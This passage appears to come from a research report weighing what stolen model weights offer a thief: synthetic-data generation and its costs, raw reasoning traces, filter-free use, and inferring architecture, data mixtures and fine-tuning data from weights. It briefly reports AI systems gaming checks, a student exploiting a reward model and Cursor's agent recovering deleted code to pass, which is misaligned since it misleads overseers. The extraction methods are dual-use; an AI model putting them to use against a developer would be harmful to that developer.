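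The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a measurement rises through four layers as 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model, and as 10, 11, 13 and 14 in another. The correlation is 0.99, though all the values differ. Independently trained models could show similar trends because their developers use similar designs and training methods. A figure of 0.927 therefore means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high, and how far the score falls when someone expands and retrains a model. Records of the training run, or early checkpoints that show the weights developing from random numbers, would be much better evidence of independence.

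All of these checks need the suspect model's weights. An outsider could examine Pangu's because Huawei had published them. If a thief only sells access through an API, investigators have no weights to compare and would have to rely on the model's answers or on evidence from inside the company.

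## How much is a stolen model worth as a producer of training data?

A thief can also use the stolen model unchanged to write or judge training data for another model. The new model can have any design and any tokenizer, because only text passes between them. But an API customer can buy text too, so having the weights helps only where it makes the data better, cheaper or possible to get at all. How much it helps varies a lot with the kind of data.

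| Product | How developers make it | How they filter it | What the weights add to API access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten web text | A model rewrites documents as clearer prose, questions, tables or tutorials | They check that the rewrite keeps the meaning | A lower price per token |
| Question-and-answer sets | A model writes questions and answers each one several times | They compare the answers with each other or with a known answer | Many cheap attempts per question |
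| Reasoning traces | A model works through problems at length | They keep traces that end in a correct answer | The raw chain of thought, unaltered |
| Records of agents using tools | A model carries out tasks with real or simulated tools | They check whether the task succeeded | The reasoning between steps, and no limits on use |
| Judgements | A model compares or grades answers | They repeat each judgement and average | Volume, and a judge that the thief can retrain |

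A stolen copy also runs without the provider's filters, but it keeps the refusals the model learned in post-training because those are part of the weights.

### Rewritten web text

Good web text is limited, and training on the same text repeatedly brings diminishing gains. Developers can get more out of that text by having a model rewrite it. They give this model, the generator, a web page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into questions and answers, and then train the new model on a mixture of rewritten and real pages. Most of the facts come from the page, so the generator doesn't need to have learned them.

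*Kimi K2* (2025) compares training on repeated text with training on rewritten text. Moonshot AI trained an early checkpoint of the model on wiki text and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8 per cent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9 per cent after a single pass over ten different rewritten versions. The generator model rewrote long documents piece by piece, and an automatic check compared the meaning of each passage with its source. When the team applied the method to other large collections, it rewrote each of them at most twice.

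Rewriting can turn a small stock of text into much more training data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 400 million parameters had real text for only 15 per cent of its training budget, and synthetic text made from that real text filled the rest. Each real token was then worth 8.6 ordinary ones, and the model did slightly better than one trained entirely on fresh real text. With real text for only 5 per cent of the budget, each real token was worth 3.4 ordinary ones, which wasn't enough to make up for the shortage.

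The largest study of synthetic data in pre-training comes mostly from Meta. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss as ordinary text alone five to ten times faster.

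The team also had its generator write textbook chapters from keywords, so that the facts had to come from the generator's weights. A mixture with two thirds of these chapters did worse than web text alone, and a mixture with one third did better than web text only after about 20 billion tokens. Microsoft's Phi models had made this kind of data well known. According to Kang and colleagues, the 2024 report on Phi-4 claims better reasoning but acknowledges weaker grounding in facts and a higher risk of invented ones.

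*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports bigger gains from rewriting, though it comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60 per cent web text and 40 per cent synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of web text alone, a speed-up of 7.7 times. Some of that speed-up must come from choosing better pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a selected high-quality collection and compared the result with lightly curated web text. The speed-up was 2.7 times against Nvidia's rewritten text, which also started from selected pages.

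### Does a stronger model write better pretraining text?

All of these gains came from fairly small generators. A stolen frontier model would be worth more here only if better models produced better rewrites, and three groups have tested that. DatologyAI varied the size of a Llama 3 generator. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to turn web pages into maths problems with solutions. The table shows the average test scores of student models with about a billion parameters. The two columns use different tests, so their scores can't be compared.

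| Size of the generator | Llama 3 generators | Gemma 3 generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No synthetic text | 45.5 | 11.8 |
| 270 million | – | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 47.3 | 15.3 |
| 3 or 4 billion | 48.8 | 15.1 |
| 8 or 12 billion | 49.2 | 14.7 |
| 27 billion | – | 14.8 |

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and was consistently worse for polished prose.

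General ability does not predict the quality of the rewrites either. DatologyAI compared four generators from different families, and OLMo-2-7B, which scored lowest on general tests, produced the best training data, though the differences were small. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that very consistent output is part of the reason some generators produce worse data. SmolLM2's text trained better students than text from Qwen 3, a model of the same size, even though Qwen 3 always wrote a problem and a solution as instructed and SmolLM2 finished only 68 per cent of its solutions. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's openings varied widely. A frontier model that follows instructions very reliably might have the same weakness.

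Some evidence points the other way. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a Llama model with one billion parameters produced no useful rewrites, and that stronger students gained more from rewriting than weaker ones. Niklaus and colleagues also found that a generator with 4 billion parameters did better than one with one billion on a complicated instruction that asks the generator to plan before it writes. None of these experiments used a generator above 70 billion parameters or a student anywhere near the frontier. Still, results that stay flat as the generator grows leave little reason to steal a frontier model for this purpose.

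Lawful developers seem content to use open models to produce training data. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes using Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of German web text that had scored poorly for educational value. Models trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. SKT, a South Korean company, used both its own models and stronger open models to write new pretraining data, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The data was for a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens.

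### What a trillion tokens costs

Generating a trillion tokens with the invented model, which has 100 billion active parameters, takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Assume that an H100 chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a fifth of its peak, and rents for $2 an hour. The job then takes

2 × 10²³ / (2 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁹ seconds, or about 280,000 chip-hours

and costs $0.56 million. At an assumed API list price of $20 per million output tokens, the same text costs $20 million, or 36 times as much.

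The assumed speed is optimistic. Niklaus and colleagues report that an earlier project, REWIRE, took about 352,000 H100-hours to generate 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That is 4.4 × 10¹³ operations per second per H100, counting only the output tokens. Their own run, with a much smaller generator, reached about 3 × 10¹³.

| Useful operations per second | Share of peak | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | API price as a multiple |
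| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 140,000 | $0.28 million | 72 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20% | 280,000 | $0.56 million | 36 |
| 4.4 × 10¹³ (REWIRE) | 4.4% | 1.3 million | $2.5 million | 8 |
| 10¹³ | 1% | 5.6 million | $11 million | 1.8 |

Even at REWIRE's speed, the thief pays an eighth of the list price, and 1,000 chips finish the job in under eight weeks. The multiple isn't the provider's profit margin, because outsiders usually don't know the size of the model behind a price. If the model had 300 billion active parameters, running a stolen copy would cost three times as much, and the multiple in the second row would fall from 36 to 12. The estimate also leaves out bulk discounts and the cost of processing prompts, both for the thief and for a paying customer.

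For rewriting web pages, the relevant comparison is with a small model, not the API. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, in about 14,700 chip-hours. At that rate, a trillion tokens would cost about $60,000. Using the stolen model at the speed assumed above would cost at least nine times as much, for text that may be no better. The stolen model's saving over the API matters for data that small models can't write.

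### Model collapse

A standard objection to all synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output get worse. Suppose a phrase appears once per million phrases of real text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million phrases. The chance that the phrase never appears in the output is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a student trained only on this output has no evidence that the phrase exists, and neither does a later model trained only on the student's output. Over several generations, rare material disappears and mistakes accumulate.

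Kang and colleagues trace the formal account of this process, called model collapse, to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2023. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that synthetic text could cause collapse even when it made up as little as 1 per cent of the training data. That experiment used simple stories and a model with 124 million parameters.

The usual reply is to keep the real text. In the example, a student that also trains on the original text still sees the rare phrase, even if the generator leaves it out. Later experiments mostly support this. Kang and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that unlimited training could reach, and it was lower for every mixture of synthetic and web text than for web text alone. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, students averaged 12.3 when trained only on rewritten tutorials and 14.3 when trained on half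 tutorials and half web text. The real text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense, and made almost no difference on maths problems (15.2 against 15.3).

Studies disagree on how much real text a student model needs. Kang and colleagues found the best share of rewritten text to be about 30 per cent, while Niklaus and colleagues found 60 to 80 per cent. Kang's group measured loss on ordinary prose, which favours training data with more ordinary prose. Niklaus's group measured test scores, which favour text that looks like questions and answers. At either share, a stolen model could supply a large part of the training data.

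The textbook chapters that Kang's generator wrote from keywords did show the pattern the collapse papers predict, particularly with small amounts of training data. The danger therefore seems greatest when the generator has to supply the content as well as the wording. Kang and colleagues also studied only one round of training on synthetic text. A thief who trains one student on a stolen model's output is doing one round too and can easily add public web text, although the stolen model was probably trained on some synthetic text itself. The objection applies more strongly to a thief who cannot steal again and trains a series of models, each on the output of the last.

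### How checking can lift a student above its teacher

A student model trained on everything its teacher writes also learns the teacher's mistakes. If a program can check the answers, the developer can keep only the correct ones and train the student on better work than the teacher usually produces.

In rejection sampling, developers have the teacher model attempt each problem many times and keep only the correct solutions. If the teacher solves each of a set of hard problems in 5 per cent of its attempts, it will find at least one correct solution to 56 per cent of the problems with 16 attempts at each, and to 96 per cent with 64. Every answer in the resulting training set is right, even though 19 out of 20 of the teacher's answers were wrong.

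Reinforcement learning uses the same check without a separate teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's report on its reasoning model, describes how a base model learned from its own attempts at maths, coding and logic problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran the result against a set of tests. The training program then scored each attempt against the others:

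A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. If 2 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each correct attempt gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without a better model to imitate.

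This success weakens the case for stealing a teacher, since anyone with an open base model, enough problems and an automatic check can do the same. A strong teacher still saves a lot of work on the hardest problems. If it solves a problem once in 20 attempts and a weaker model only once in 1,000, the weaker model needs 50 times as many attempts to produce one correct solution. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the strong model's 20 attempts use 400,000 tokens, which cost $8 at the assumed API price. With the weights, they cost 22 cents if the chips reach the assumed speed and a dollar if they reach only REWIRE's. At the API price, 100,000 such problems would cost $800,000.

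The check has to be very reliable when most attempts fail. Suppose again that 5 per cent of the answers are right, and that the check accepts all of them but also accepts 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 16 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones, nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. A formal proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the original question meant. Software tests miss bugs that nobody thought to test for. Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct final number, and a student that trains on the whole solution learns the faulty reasoning too.

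Developers can generate the problems too. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) presents a method for turning ordinary pretraining documents into large amounts of maths training data. New problems have no answer key, so developers often have the model answer each one many times and use the most common answer as the label. This produces better labels than a single attempt. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, its accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. But voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

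### Reasoning traces and DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

Stolen weights add the most as a source of reasoning traces, because providers usually hide the raw chain of thought. DeepSeek demonstrated the value of such traces by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output and publishing the results. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the teacher. The training set had 800,000 curated examples, according to the model card that *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) cites. DeepSeek states that the students reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of Arabic language tasks, repeats DeepSeek's claim that the 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several standard tests.

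A set of that size is cheap to generate. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the set would total 8 billion tokens. Generating it would cost an API customer $160,000, and someone holding the invented model's weights about $4,500 in chip time at the assumed speed. If the developer made 16 attempts for every example kept, the costs would rise to $2.6 million and $71,000. A company can afford either, so for this product, access to the reasoning matters more than the price.

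In Jiang's experiment, hiding the reasoning more than halved the student's maths score. A provider could also alter the reasoning it shows customers. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting each trace after the model has finished, keeping the answer the same but making the steps harder to learn from. Someone who runs a stolen model privately gets the original trace.

Raw traces aren't always good training data, though. The first version of R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek restarted training with a few thousand conversational examples and added a reward for staying in one language, although that reward slightly lowered the model's performance. It then sampled new answers, filtered them and trained on the rest. A thief whose stolen model has similar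 problems would have to do some of this cleaning before using its traces.

R1's weights are public, so anyone can generate as much of its raw reasoning as they want. Stealing another model therefore adds only as much as its reasoning improves on the best that open models can produce. That improvement may be large on problems that open models almost never solve, and close to zero on problems they solve easily.

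### Records of agents using tools

An agent record contains a task, the model's reasoning, each command it sent to a tool, and what the tool returned. The web has few such records, so developers make their own. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot built a pipeline that generates tools, agents and tasks and has a model carry out the tasks in simulated and real environments. On its Kimi website, the company describes the pipeline as a basis for large-scale rejection sampling. The same model can play several parts, such as a customer changing a booking, the airline's software, and the agent using that software.

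*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites reports on five Chinese model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, as evidence that synthetic data is the core of reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that their developers have released neither the data nor detailed descriptions of how they made it. A stolen model could partly fill this gap. The weights don't include the developer's tasks and simulated tools, but the model learned from them, and the thief can use it to generate as many demonstrations of the resulting behaviour on new tasks as they like.

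Holding the weights has practical advantages for producing these long records. The thief sees the reasoning between tool calls, which an API may hide, and can run thousands of copies for days without reaching a usage limit. The thief also avoids the provider's filters, which can stop a long task partway, particularly in computer security, where legitimate and harmful work look alike. The cost estimates above rely on a rule of thumb that gives figures too low for very long records.

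Success is easy to check when a task leaves a definite result, such as a booking in a simulated database or a program that passes its tests. But agents get around weak checks, as Cursor's model did when it recovered deleted code from a cache. The thief therefore still has to build good environments, which may take more work than generating the records.

That bottleneck may shrink. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a way to generate tool-use records from ordinary text without defining tools beforehand, and reports significant gains for models trained on them. The tool responses in these records are invented, so the records can teach the form of tool use, but no program has confirmed that the actions would have succeeded.

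### Judgements as a reward signal

No program can decide whether a research report, a poem or advice to a friend is right, so developers use a model's judgement instead. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek gave its V3 model a question with two answers and asked which was better. It repeated each comparison four times, putting the answers in random order because models tend to favour one position, and averaged the scores. It kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred answers weren't longer overall. It used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which has the same architecture as R1 plus a part that outputs a score. The reward model then graded answers during reinforcement learning.

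A student trained in this way learns to give answers the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. DeepSeek avoided reward models for maths and code because, in long training runs, the student found answers that scored well without being good. For general questions, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that more steps could cause the same problem. A better judge should be harder to fool, so a stolen frontier model could be valuable here, especially to a developer whose own models are weak. Of the products in this section, a stronger model's judgements are the hardest to replace with an automatic check or a small open model. However, none of the studies above measured how much a stronger judge improves the student.

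A holder of the weights can run the model as a judge cheaply, because a judge mostly reads text and writes very little. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the judge would read all 16 billion tokens of the attempts. For the invented model, that takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $9,000 of chip time at the assumed speed. The holder can also read the judge's confidence directly from its logits. If the judge would choose answer A with a probability of 0.7, one forward pass gives that number, whereas four sampled verdicts would estimate it with a standard error of 0.23.

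The holder can also train the judge. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had the model grade its own answers to open-ended tasks against written criteria, and kept training it as a critic on tasks with checkable answers so that its grading improved along with its answers.

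## What do the weights reveal about how the model was made?

A thief who wants to build better models, and not only reuse the stolen one, would like to know how its developer made it. The sizes of the tables in the weights file show most of the architecture. Learning about the training data is harder and takes statistics and usually a second file for comparison. The training settings leave even fainter traces. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, and in many of the experiments researchers could check their results against the original training data, which a thief would not have.

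### Reading the design from the file

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and described their design, so anyone can compare the description with the files. A weights file is a collection of named tables of numbers whose sizes follow from the design. The embedding table, for example, has a row for every token in the vocabulary, containing the numbers that represent that token. The vocabulary size below comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the web version of the model card, and the other figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*.

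| Feature | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens | 201,088 tokens | Rows in the embedding table |
| Layers | 36 | 24 | Number of times the same set of tables repeats |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 | Number of expert blocks, and size of the router that chooses among them |
| Queries sharing each key and value | 8 | 8 | Relative sizes of the query and key tables |
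| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 | Not in the table sizes; a setting in the software |
| Longest text | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Not in the table sizes; a setting in the software |

Someone who has the file but not the settings can often find the settings by trial and error. For example, the router gives every expert a score, and the software runs a set number of the highest-scoring ones. A thief who did not know that gpt-oss uses four could run the model with one, two, four and eight and see which number gives the best predictions of ordinary text. Each guess can be tested quickly, because scoring a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 20 seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. The search would take longer if several settings were unknown.

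Outsiders soon rebuilt the models. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a personal blog's account of rewriting the software for the 20-billion-parameter model, lists how its design differs from that of Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. Some of these differences add numbers to the weights file. gpt-oss has biases (constants added after each multiplication), which Qwen3 lacks, and "attention sinks", learned values that let the attention step give part of its weight to no token. It also stores its experts in a compressed format called MXFP4. Other differences appear only in the code, such as layers that alternate between using the whole text and using only a recent stretch of it. OpenAI had also published code, so the rebuilders did not have to guess the design.

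Training choices can be harder to see in the weights than design choices. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* traces how OpenAI's open designs changed after GPT-2. GPT-2 had a table with a learned list of numbers for each position in the text. gpt-oss computes positions by a fixed rule, so a reader of its weight file would notice that the table is missing. GPT-2's developers also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout adds no weights, so the weight tables are the same size with or without it. Raschka says developers have largely given it up because language models are usually trained on each token only once, which leaves little risk of overfitting.

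That explanation comes from research outside the file. The file shows that OpenAI chose 128 experts with four in use, but not whether it tried 64 or 256 first, or how much worse they performed. A rival can copy the choice and skip some experiments, but will not know how the choice should change in a larger model.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

OpenAI says little about the training data for gpt-oss beyond its size (trillions of tokens of text), its focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and its cutoff of June 2024. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post from September 2025, uses the embedding table to try to infer more. Each token's row starts random and changes as the model trains on text containing that token, so unusual rows may indicate tokens with an unusual training history.

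The post measures each row's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens have a length of around 2, while the longest rows exceed 200. According to the post, the short rows belong to tokens that never occurred in training. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, and nothing in the data would have counteracted it for these tokens. The longest English rows belong to words such as "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover", which are common in general or typical of reasoning about code. This might mean OpenAI finished training with reinforcement learning on coding, but the post also offers other explanations.

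Many of the long rows outside English belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. OpenAI's tokenizer has single tokens for them, presumably because the text used to build it contained a lot of spam. The tokens alone don't show whether the models later trained on these phrases, so the post's author asked several models to translate 50 of the tokens, four times each. A model receives each token as one unit, without its characters, so it can only know the meaning if it saw the token in training. GPT-5 translated more than a third of the phrases correctly all four times and got many others wrong every time. The author concludes that the recognised phrases were in GPT-5's training data.

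GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses essentially the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's open weights showed which tokens were worth asking GPT-5 about. A thief who has one of a developer's models could likewise learn something about the developer's related models.

The phrases that models recognised more often also had more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. GitHub hosts lists of phrases for content filters to block, which may be how the phrases got into the training data. The post acknowledges that they may also just be more common across the internet. A commenter objected that many influences affect the length of a row, and that separating them would require training models with and without the suspected cause. The translation test is stronger evidence than the row lengths, but it establishes only that certain phrases occurred somewhere in the training data.

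### Data mixtures inferred from the tokenizer

A tokenizer can reveal the proportions of different kinds of text that the developer used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to estimate them. The tokenizer is a small file separate from the weights, but a thief needs a copy because the model is useless without it.

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text into a new token, then repeats this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order, so it shows which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the text used to build it contained a lot of computer code.

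Suppose the text was a mixture of English and code, with an English share of a. Out of every 1,000 pairs, "t" followed by "h" accounts for 30 in English and 5 in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break accounts for none in English and 20 in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then

20 × (1 − a) ≥ 30 × a + 5 × (1 − a)

and English can have made up at most a third of the text. Other merges set lower limits, and thousands of them together leave little room. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in their own samples of each kind of text, which never match the developer's exactly, so their program looks for the proportions that break these inequalities by the least.

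The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of text, 100 for each setting. With five languages in the mixture, the typical error in each language's share was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. The error was higher for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, at about 1.3 points, because their vocabularies overlap. The method depends on having samples similar to the text used to build the tokenizer. In a test with ten languages, the error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points when pairs were counted in Wikipedia articles but the tokenizer was built from general web pages.

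The team estimated that code made up 63 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58 per cent of the text used to train the tokenizer for Anthropic's early Claude models. They also estimated that 39 per cent of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's.

These are estimates for the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate 23 per cent for the tokenizer and suspect that Meta trained it on a different mixture. The two datasets probably differ for gpt-oss as well. Its tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, but OpenAI describes the model's training data as mostly English.

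A thief gains little here, because companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Hayase and colleagues did not need any weights. A stolen copy would help only where the developer keeps the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

### Finding substitutes for the fine-tuning data

Someone with checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the first from the second to see how fine-tuning changed each weight. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to search public text for documents that would have had a similar effect on the weights.

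For each candidate document, SELECT computes how training on it would change the earlier checkpoint, then checks whether that change points towards the later one. For example, fine-tuning might change the weights of a two-weight model by +0.3 and −0.1. If document A would change them by +0.02 and −0.01, its score is 0.3 × 0.02 + (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 0.007. If document B would change them by +0.01 and +0.03, its score is zero, so SELECT ranks A higher.

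Picking the 1,000 highest-scoring documents gave poor results because they were too alike. SELECT therefore adds documents one at a time and accounts for their combined effect. Fine-tuning follows a curved path between the checkpoints, so SELECT also repeats the calculation at points along the straight line between them. To reduce computation, the researchers used only compressed gradients from the last layer.

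In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters to sort short texts into categories, using 10,000 examples. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the real training data, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of new models trained on different data.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | The real training data |
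| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

SELECT also worked for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on web documents. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better), was 3.31 with random passages, 2.30 with chosen ones and 2.01 with the real data. Measured by loss, the chosen passages closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between random passages and the real data.

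These results show that the difference between two checkpoints contains usable information about the fine-tuning data, but SELECT finds replacements for that data and does not reconstruct it. In the Llama test, the passages SELECT chose were hardly more similar to the real ones than random passages were, by the team's measures. But if the real data is in the public pool, the method can help locate it.

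The researchers assumed that the searcher knows the optimizer and the number of training steps. A wrong guess about the optimizer seems to do little harm. For a smaller Llama model fine-tuned with Adam, perplexity was 2.15 when they retrained with Adam and at most 2.38 when they used a different optimizer. With random passages, it was 3.4 or more.

A more serious limitation is that a thief needs the earlier checkpoint, which the developer may keep on other machines. The fine-tuning in these tests was also brief and narrow. A commercial model goes through several rounds of post-training on many kinds of material, and their effects are mixed together in the difference between the two checkpoints. Morris and colleagues say it remains unknown how much information about training data one can extract from weights.

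### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A model can also write out some of its training data if it receives the right prompt. In post-training, developers introduce markers that show where each user message and each answer begins. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave models only the marker that opens a user message, and the models wrote both a message and an answer. This text tends to resemble post-training data because the markers were introduced at that stage.

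The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all its training data. They compared every sample with the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. They found almost no copies when comparing letter by letter, because small changes, such as different numbers in a multiple-choice question, lower the score a lot. So they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to a real example was at least 0.95. By this measure, they found at least ten times as many matches. One generated maths question with a worked answer scored 0.986 against a real example when compared by meaning, but only 0.699 when compared letter by letter.

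The cutoff is a matter of judgement, and a model can produce a question similar to a training example without having memorised it. For someone who wants to build a model, a better test is whether the samples can replace the original data. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 extracted ones, which they had filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. The table shows the results, in per cent, on six of their eight tests.

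| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The extracted data did about as well as the original except on harder maths and on following precise instructions, for which the team suspects there were too few examples. The extracted data came to about 850 million tokens. Generating that many with the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would cost less than $500 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, not counting discarded samples.

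The researchers were more surprised to find that models repeat tasks from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and never directly trains a model to reproduce the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public maths problems, reproduced some of them word for word. It gave some questions a probability a million times higher than before the training. In another experiment, the team trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 57,000 problems, then had it generate 100,000 problems. They filtered these with Gemini and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of those left. It did about as well on four maths tests as the model trained on the original problems.

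Some of the training tasks can therefore be recovered from a weights file, even though the file does not literally contain them. The retraining results do not show how much of the benefit comes from memorized examples, because samples that the model made up in the same style would also be useful, as the synthetic data experiments in the previous section showed, and Gemini removed the bad ones. A thief could not tell memorized examples from made-up ones without the original data, though the difference might not matter for training a new model.

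The method needs control over the markers, which providers of closed models don't give users. Barbero and colleagues say that imitating the markers through an API would be harder but not necessarily impossible. Of the ways to learn about training data, this one benefits most directly from having the weights, since it needs only one checkpoint and no knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

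### Traces of the training steps

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also changes how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same 10,000 web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted one model's from the other's and averaged the results.

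To interpret this average difference, they converted it into the tokens it most resembled and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector. Steering pushed the model's text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model began to write about baking methods when asked for a joke.

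The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent without the activation results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified most of the details for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

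A thief would learn much less about a commercial model this way. Minder and colleagues found that the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. They suspect the traces of narrow fine-tuning are a form of overfitting to examples that all share one subject. When they mixed in as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning data, the agents no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. The method could still expose a late, narrow addition to a model. It worked about equally well when the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

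All of these comparisons need an earlier checkpoint, which a thief generally can't calculate from the post-trained model alone. Each weight is the sum of its earlier value and the change that post-training made, and the file contains only the sum. A weight of 0.54 may have been 0.50 and risen by 0.04, or 0.60 and fallen by 0.06.

Someone with several fine-tuned versions of the same base model can recover the base if the changes are simple enough. LoRA, for example, builds its change to each table of weights from a small number of rows and columns. Suppose someone has three versions, A, B and C, with separate LoRA changes merged into their weights. Subtracting B from A removes the base and leaves a mixture of A's and B's changes, and subtracting C from A leaves a mixture of A's and C's. In general, the rows and columns that the two mixtures share belong to A's change, which is enough to work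 out that change. Subtracting it from A leaves the base, though the result is exact only without rounding. A company that keeps many lightly adapted versions of one model could be exposed to this, but someone who steals a single, heavily post-trained checkpoint has no other versions to compare it with.

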